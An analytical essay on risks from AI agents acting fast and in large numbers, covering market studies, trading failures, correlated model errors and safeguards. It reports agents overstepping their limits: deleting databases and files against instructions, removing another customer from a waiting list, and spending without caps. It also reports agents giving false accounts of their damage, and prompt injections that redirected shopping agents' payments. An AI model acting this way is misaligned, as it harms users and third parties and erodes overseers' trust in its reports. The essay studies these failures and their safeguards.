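where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 for exactly the right meal gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $18.

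The agents could shop very well. When the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. With a more realistic keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that ignored the extras and picked the cheapest place with the right menu.

The agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to do little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

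Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. In some markets, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did. In the weakest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but in this case the first offer was about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as the third.

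Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a later one is better. Suppose one restaurant answers in a second and charges $24, while another takes five seconds and charges $18 for the same meal. A customer whose agent doesn't wait pays $6 more, and the slower restaurant learns that it should spend money on faster replies rather than lower prices. If many customers' agents had the same habit, the fastest business could win most of the orders.

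This may be one of the easier problems to fix. The program running the agent could collect offers for a minute, then show them to the model together. The leading models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, so they might compare the offers more fairly. The small model Qwen3-4B would still be a poor choice, because it picked the third of three identical businesses 57–67% of the time.

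The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards, claimed 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injections, including a fake emergency notice that accused competitors of an E. coli outbreak and credit card fraud. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, but the fake emergency notice sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business.

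These models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents people now use. Newer models may well be harder to trick, but it is less clear that they will be more patient, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate and also among the quickest to accept a first offer. The simulated businesses also couldn't learn from one sale to the next, whereas real sellers would soon notice which replies won orders.

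### Competing for scarce places

Speed matters even more when there aren't enough places for everyone. Google promotes AP2 partly as a way for agents to buy limited-run tickets "the moment they're on sale". This could help a nurse who is on shift when sales open, but it puts people who book by hand at a disadvantage.

Suppose a fitness class is full and someone cancels at a random time. One member checks the booking page eight times a day, and another has an agent that checks every minute. The agent will find the free place after half a minute on average. The first member gets the place only by checking before the agent does, which would happen about once in 360 cancellations.

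If 50 members all use such agents, none of them has an advantage over the others, and a member without an agent has almost no chance of getting a place. The gym's website also has to handle 72,000 checks a day for a single class.

Agents can also keep trying when a website is overloaded. If each attempt to reach a ticket site's checkout has a one-in-twenty chance of working, a person who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries 200 times is almost certain to get through if tickets don't run out first.

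A less obvious problem is that agents may reserve places their users don't end up needing. Many booking sites let customers reserve before paying or cancel later for free, which works because few people make reservations they probably won't use. An agent could hold tables at five restaurants while its user decides where to eat on Saturday. If 40 people's agents did this, even with no harm intended, they would hold 200 tables and eventually release at least 160, perhaps too late for the restaurants to find other guests. The payment schemes would do little to prevent this, because an agent needs a mandate to complete a purchase but not to make a free reservation.

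A deposit would make unnecessary holds expensive. For tickets, the seller could accept requests for a day and then choose buyers at random, so speed wouldn't matter. But anyone who can enter under several names would have better odds, which brings back the problem of fake accounts.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 an agent in Australia, asked by its user to book a popular fitness class, reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the agent removed another customer from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

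ABC News reported the case on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published advice about it the next day. ASD (2026) says the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. The agency calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, achieving a goal in a way that technically fits the instruction but conflicts with what the user intended.

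The other customer had no agreement with the agent or its user and couldn't object beforehand. AP2's limits wouldn't have protected that customer, because they cover what an agent buys, where it buys and how much it spends, not what it does to other people's bookings.

ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially when these may affect other users. This would help only if the request for approval explained what the agent was about to do. Most people would agree to "Move you up the waiting list?", but far fewer would agree if the request said that the agent would remove another customer to do it. The agency also advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but booking a gym class probably seemed low-risk.

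### A $23.7 million book about flies

Sellers' software can cause trouble without breaking any rules or even using AI. In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies on Amazon each cost well over a million dollars, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

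Eisen watched the prices and worked out how the two sellers were setting them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of about 27%. Starting from $100, bordeebook's price would have been $127 after one round, $161 after two and $1,078 after ten. After n rounds it would have been 100 × 1.2684ⁿ, which reaches $23.7 million when n is about 52. At one round a day, that takes just over seven weeks. Eisen did not see the beginning, but the calculation fits what happened later. Ten rounds from the first prices Eisen saw give a figure within $40 of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93.

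Both rules probably made sense to the sellers. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than the competition. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy. It may have planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered the book, so it needed to charge more than profnath did, and to rely on its better reviews to attract buyers at the higher price.

Each rule would have worked if the rival's price had stayed the same. But each seller's price depended on the other's, and neither program used any estimate of what a reader might pay. The product of the two multipliers was above 1, so the prices had to keep rising. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

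A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise. With a starting price of $100 and a ceiling of $200, profnath would have reached its limit in the fourth round. Bordeebook would then have charged $254.12, and both prices would have stayed there. $200 may still have been too much for the book, but a ceiling keeps the mistake small enough for someone to correct later.

The rise ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Presumably a person had noticed, and there is no sign that anyone bought the book at the higher prices. A human shopper is very unlikely to pay millions of dollars for a textbook, but an agent told only to buy the cheapest new copy might try, unless it had a spending limit or could recognise that the price was unreasonable.

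An agent that sets prices might also detect that $23.7 million is absurd, which the sellers' simple programs could not. But agents can change prices much more often than once a day. At one round a minute, the same two rules would raise a price from $100 to $23.7 million in 52 minutes, and trading programs on financial markets react far faster.

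## How much damage can one mistake do before someone stops it?

The two booksellers' programs needed about seven weeks to reach $23.7 million, so either seller had plenty of time to notice. Faster software leaves people less time. The harm that a faulty process does before someone halts it is roughly

harm = actions per minute × share that are wrong × harm per wrong action × minutes until someone stops it

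Suppose a clerk handles one refund request every two minutes and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the shop $40. If a supervisor finds the problem after four hours, the shop has lost about $48. An agent with the same error rate that handles 100 requests a minute would lose the shop $9,600 in the same four hours. To limit the loss to $48, the supervisor would have to stop the agent after 72 seconds.

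The agent has also done 200 times as much work. Two hundred clerks would have made $9,600 worth of mistakes too, so speed alone doesn't make an agent worse per refund. Speed matters much more when one misunderstanding makes every decision wrong. If the clerk misreads the refund policy and gets every request wrong for four hours, the shop loses $4,800, compared with $960,000 if the agent makes the same mistake. Two hundred clerks would be unlikely to all misread the policy in the same way.

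The time to detection can also depend on the size of the losses. At a 1% error rate, the agent loses $40 a minute, so an alarm set at $1,000 would go off after 25 minutes for the agent and after 83 hours of work for the clerk. Such an alarm removes most of the agent's disadvantage, but only if it measures losses as they happen. If a person then takes ten minutes to respond, the agent loses another $400 and the clerk another $2.

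The share of wrong actions is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as wrong. In the worst results of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, agents made unintended changes to code in 59% of cases and modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks. They often appeared to complete the task anyway. Many such changes probably do little harm, but deleting a single database can destroy months of a company's work.

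### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the error in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

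Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its eight servers still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked.

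When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers had their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them.

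Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute, nearly all of them wrong, at an average cost of $115 each. By the formula, it was losing roughly $10 million a minute. At that pace, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

Knight's staff could have found the error before it cost anything. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

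After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At their average rate of growth, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it or sound an alarm. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this made things worse by turning on Power Peg there as well.

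### The Flash Crash

Trading programs can also do great harm when each one works as its owner intended. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, about 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% of their value within minutes and then rebounded, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the SEC, traces that day's market fall to one large sale. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against market losses by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its program set the pace of sales by how much other traders had recently bought and sold.

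Trading volume is a reasonable guide to demand when buyers want to keep what they buy. But many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments. Suppose a program sells one contract for every ten that changed hands in the previous minute. If it sells 1,000 contracts and high-frequency traders resell each one five times, volume rises by 5,000. The program then sells another 500, even though demand hasn't grown.

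Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone could have filled those offers in about 23 seconds.

At that moment the exchange, CME, automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard exists because many investors leave instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can trigger the next. IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

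The five-second pause was too short for most people to work out what had happened, but it interrupted the rapid reselling and gave software time to place new orders. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return and restoring balance to the market. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the pause helped.

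According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after important news. A pause brings back buyers who think the price has fallen too far. If a war or a bank failure has made shares less valuable, those buyers may not exist.

### The limits that followed, and the dispute

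In June 2010 the SEC approved rules, called circuit breakers, that automatically halt trading in individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). That November the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits.

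These rules deal with different problems. Knight's mistaken trades contributed to a price change of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved, so a halt based on price would have missed most of the error. A limit on Knight's own positions would have caught it almost immediately. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the market access rule, the first case under that rule.

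What started the Flash Crash is still disputed. The fund manager Waddell & Reed, widely identified as the seller, said in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall, that the market normally absorbed sales of that size easily, and that the price had risen during part of its sale. Euromoney reported that some traders were also unconvinced by the official account. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. The case for a pause doesn't depend on what started the fall.

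### When agents delete things

AI agents usually act much more slowly than trading programs because they consult a language model at each step, but a single step can do a lot of damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar accusation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though a person can also delete a folder of 48,000 files with one command. In such cases, most of the damage comes from the formula's third term, the harm per wrong action.

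In the best-known case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that the agent's user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to figures cited in *SNARE* (2026). The agent said the data could not be restored, but the user restored it by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

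Other owners recovered less. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. The agent reported, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," which became the title of Antipov's article (2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's new season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The show was weeks from release and the backup also failed, so the producers have to edit the season again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

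An agent can also lose the instruction that was supposed to prevent the damage. In 2026 the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) repeats the director's explanation that the agent left this instruction out when it summarised its conversation history. Agents summarise long conversations because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

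*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused any known harm. Lost instructions, like the one in the Meta case, contributed to the problem in 28 of the reports.

In reports of harm or attacks that recorded when the user found out, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The table shows how much of the damage users could repair, where this was known.

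| Could the user undo the damage? | Share of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, easily | 31% |
| Yes, with a lot of effort | 29% |
| Only in part | 17% |
| No | 23% |

Most users noticed the damage at once, but 40% of it was at least partly permanent. Noticing quickly doesn't help much if the agent has already finished deleting. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account.

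These percentages describe only what people chose to report. Someone who loses a folder and restores it in a minute is unlikely to write about it, so permanent damage is probably overrepresented. The reports probably also undercount harm that nobody has noticed. Larger collections have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 events, some of which researchers only demonstrated, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases that involved no attacker. Neither figure gives a failure rate, which would require knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

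### When agents run up bills

Wasted money is easier to measure. In May 2026 someone asked an agent to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to experiment with internet technology. Lan Tian (2026) gives a participant's account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent rented five powerful servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. Cross (2026) says in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server costing $5–10 a month could have done the job. The agent had no spending cap and did not need anyone's approval. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

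A financial company's agent spent money much faster, about $50,000 in under an hour. It was correcting accounting records when it came across a corrupted entry, and it kept trying to repair the entry instead of stopping. It made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in that time, which also disrupted live transactions. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, takes the case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant.

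A slow loss can grow larger than a fast one if nobody notices it. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used Claude for coding tasks, and that nobody noticed the cost for nearly five months. That is about $8 a minute, roughly a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total was 36 times as high. By contrast, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught an agent that had wasted about $1,000 over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*).

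Watching the bill is often not enough. Wiggers points out in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud companies' billing data run about a day behind. The DN42 agent's spending took place over 24 hours, so its owner could have checked the bill every hour and still learned of the problem too late.

### Nobody runs the web

Financial markets have two advantages over the web when something goes wrong. The first is that someone can stop everyone at once. CME could pause all E-mini trading because it runs the exchange. US shares trade on several exchanges, but the SEC could make all of them follow the same circuit breaker.

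The web has no such operator. Suppose a travel agency's agent misreads a spreadsheet and sends cancellations to 500 hotels. Each hotel receives one ordinary-looking request and has no reason to raise an alarm. A hotel that becomes suspicious can protect only its own bookings. The web also has no single public number, like a share price, that software can watch for sudden changes. This is partly why OpenAI's agents could post on DseWiki for about two months.

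The company whose model the agents use is probably the closest thing to an exchange operator, since it could cut them all off at once. But it may know little about what happens on the websites the agents visit, and an agent such as OpenClaw can use a different company's model.

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, and after the Flash Crash, CME Group called for uniform rules on when to do so. This does not always prevent large losses, and Knight still lost more than $460 million. On the web, a wiki can restore an old page and AWS can forgive part of a bill, but each service decides separately. Nobody can undo the disclosure once a stranger has read an email or an attacker has copied a password.

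### Logs, tests and undo buttons

An agent's mistakes can also be easier to trace and correct than a person's. A clerk may not remember why they refused a refund, but an agent's harness can record every tool it used. Developers can recreate the situation, test a correction, and give it to every copy of the agent overnight, which is much faster than retraining 200 clerks. Researchers have begun to test agents this way using real accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) includes a set of past incidents that developers can use to test other agents.

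Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that makes agents' changes reversible. It holds changes separately until the user accepts them and saves earlier versions so the agent can go back. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents discovered and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

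This is good evidence that better tools can prevent many of the losses users now suffer. But the test was small and run by the system's own designers, and users have to look at the changes before accepting them. Many already approve agents' commands without reading them because the requests come so often.

Logs have limits too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that if an agent deletes emails through a dedicated email tool, the log can identify each deletion. If the agent uses a general command line, the log may show only that it ran a command, not which emails it deleted. A log also helps only if a person or program acts on it in time. Knight had 97 warnings and could see its positions growing on screen, and its attempt to roll back the software spread the fault to seven more servers.

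Undoing an agent's work is most practical when all of it happened on its owner's computer. YoloFS can restore a deleted folder, but it couldn't have put the other customer back on the gym's waiting list.

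## Do many agents make the same mistake at once?

The harm from agents' mistakes depends partly on whether they happen on the same day. Mistakes with unrelated causes add up to a steady daily total that a business can plan for. But when many agents make a mistake for the same reason, such as misreading the same refund policy, the total can stay low for months and then jump sharply.

Suppose n agents each make an error on a given day with probability p. The expected number of errors is np, however alike the agents are. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

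np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two agents always err together. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) by itself. The rest comes from pairs, and because each agent has n − 1 others to err alongside, even a tiny r matters when n is large.

With a million agents and p = 0.001, the expected number of errors is 1,000 a day whether r is 0 or 0.01. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 32 if r = 0 and about 3,160 if r = 0.01.

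When the errors are independent, a complaints desk that can handle 1,100 cases a day will get more than it can handle on about one day in a thousand. When r = 0.01, the standard deviation is three times the average. Because the total can't fall below zero, there must be many quiet days and a few very bad ones. For example, there could be no errors for ten days and 11,000 on the eleventh, which would take the desk ten days to clear.

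Another pattern with the same average and the same r has 900 errors on 999 days and 100,900 on the thousandth. The desk has room for only 200 extra cases on an ordinary day, so it would take about 500 days to catch up. A business that knows only the average and the correlation therefore can't tell how bad its worst day will be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. In a test of 67 models, all were wrong on 5.2% of maths problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairs. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

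Adding more agents normally makes their total number of errors steadier relative to its average, but correlation between the agents' errors limits this. With a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the total for a million agents fluctuates as much, relative to its average, as the total for 100 independent agents.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

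Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would presumably choose them too. These percentages also aren't values of r, which depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation (r) was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the same measure, simulated panels of ten people provided about as much information as four to six independent judges, so people also share mistakes, but less strongly. The comparison may favour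 people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

Kohli gave every model the same questions, so the correlation of 0.39 is far too high for a million agents doing different things. If two randomly chosen agents face the same question one time in 40 and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the overall correlation falls to about 0.01. The real figure for agents online is unknown, but it would probably rise sharply if a popular shop redesigned its website and thousands of agents met the same confusing page at once.

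Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

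Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had no comparison with people. They also found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity because they responded to the same question. But they don't dispute that some answers are very common. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

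### When the agents have to act

An agent takes many steps, so it has many more ways to fail than a model answering one question. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested 22 combinations of model and harness and grouped 961 failures by specific cause. The largest group contained only 11 failures, although related combinations had more failures in common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the same broad types of failure, such as wrong facts and programming bugs, were most common in all three leading models it examined. But a broad type can include many specific causes, and "incomplete work" alone covered 163 groups in the *ProbeAgent* data.

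Both tests spread agents over many tasks, so they are weak evidence about what happens when many similar agents face the same choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with a commuting game. Each day, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

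The researchers varied what the agents learned each morning. In one version, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. In another, the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch, so that road might become congested. Groups of 20 people played two of the versions.

| Information, besides their own past journeys | Agents' average journey | People's average journey |
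| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes | Not tested |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| The less crowded road | 64 minutes | Not tested |
| The less crowded road, with the warning | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

After the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road. Each apparently expected the others to switch, so hardly any did. An agent that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. If the agents had each tossed a coin every morning, they would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than in any of the four versions.

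People stayed close to an even split, possibly because they differed more from one another. Some usually followed the advice and others usually did the opposite, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered cut the journey after the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, crowded onto one road even without the warning. The game is much simpler than the web, and every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another.

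### People follow crowds too

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Popular songs became more popular, partly by luck. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 13 models. By a standard measure, seeing earlier recommendations moved the agents' choices about nine times as far from their independent judgments as it had moved people's. When the most popular songs also came first in the list, the agents' choices moved about four times as far as people's. Models that reason before answering herded less, and with the ranked list GPT-5 was close to the human result. The comparison is rough because people heard the songs, while agents only read the lyrics.

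Agents don't always herd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a financial trading experiment in which agents seldom copied others unless instructed to maximise profit, and even then did so reluctantly.

People also herd, which is a fair objection to calling the problem new. But people usually herd by watching one another, so a website can weaken the effect by hiding vote counts. The agents on the crowded road chose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. They acted alike because their reasoning was similar, and hiding information about other users wouldn't necessarily change that.

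### Different suppliers and prompts

Agents run on models from several companies and get different instructions from their users, but this variety seems to reduce shared mistakes only slightly. In Kohli's test, errors were only slightly more correlated within a company (about 0.44) than between companies (0.39), and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the question had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran six models in three agent frameworks and found that each model's mix of failure types varied by less than two to three percentage points across frameworks.

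Giving agents different information did shorten journeys on the roads. In groups of 20 GPT agents, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when none received the warning and 95 when all did. The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on agents running on Claude and Gemini models, adding three to five minutes to their journeys. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models.

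### A better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Users have little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how choosing the same, more accurate model can harm them all. The paper considers two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank applicants with its own assessor or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

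Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, and one applicant is excellent. An algorithm ranks that applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. For a human assessor, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 90% of the time. If each uses its own assessor, the firm that chooses first gets the excellent applicant 70% of the time. When it fails, the other firm, which has an independent ranking, succeeds 77.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore gets the excellent applicant 93% of the time.

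If one firm alone gave up the algorithm, its chance of hiring the excellent applicant would fall from 45% to 43%. Both firms therefore keep it, although each would have a 47% chance if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The proof assumes that an independent second ranking is worth having and that a firm does better when its rival is less accurate.

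The loss is small here, and a good enough algorithm removes it. If the algorithm ranked the excellent applicant first 90% of the time, second 5% of the time and third 5% of the time, two firms using it would succeed 95% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to be a grave risk there.

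But averages can hide large losses for some people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure isn't purely a measure of error.

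### Visiting and retrying together

Agents that make similar choices may also use the same website at the same time. Suppose 100,000 people ask their agents to check train fares once a day. If the agents check at random times, they add about one visit a second to the railway's website. If they all check during the minute after 9 a.m., they add about 1,670 visits a second for that minute.

Early evidence reviewed in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that agents' purchases are more uniform than people's and can concentrate on a few products. In the simulated shop of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), products' market shares shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The model's preference moved from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. A similar update could make a real seller lose customers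 overnight, even if the product and its price stayed the same.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points out that uniformity is useful when agents need to agree, for example on a meeting place. But uniformity causes problems when they compete for something limited, such as a website's capacity.

An outage can synchronise agents that previously visited at different times. Their requests fail together, and if they all wait equally long before trying again, they return together. Engineers call this a retry storm. Suppose 100,000 agents are waiting for a site that has just recovered and can serve 1,000 of them a second. If they all retry every ten seconds, the site serves 1,000, turns away the rest and then sits idle for nine seconds. Serving everyone takes nearly 17 minutes. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 200 seconds, about 500 arrive each second and the site serves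 them all in under three and a half minutes. Real sites may do worse than this example without random delays, because turning requests away also uses computing power.

In *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly advises that software wait longer after each failure, add a random delay and stop after a set number of attempts. Without the random delay, the agents would all lengthen their waits in step and keep retrying at the same time. The limit on attempts matters because a backlog of retries can keep a service down after the original fault has gone. AWS's own programming tools already use random delays and a retry quota by default, according to its *Retry behavior*.

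An agent can defeat these precautions. Its harness may properly stop after three attempts and report a failure, but the model may then start again. Five restarts add 15 requests. Random delays spread out requests even if every agent runs identical software, but they can't help when 1,000 agents are trying to book the same 40 restaurant tables.

### The CrowdStrike update

A software failure in July 2024 showed what one fault can do when it is in millions of copies of a program, although it didn't involve AI agents. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on the computers of large organisations. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent Falcon a routine file of settings. The file was faulty, but a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let it through. When Falcon read the file, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*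 (2024) records that four earlier files of this type had caused no problems. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes.

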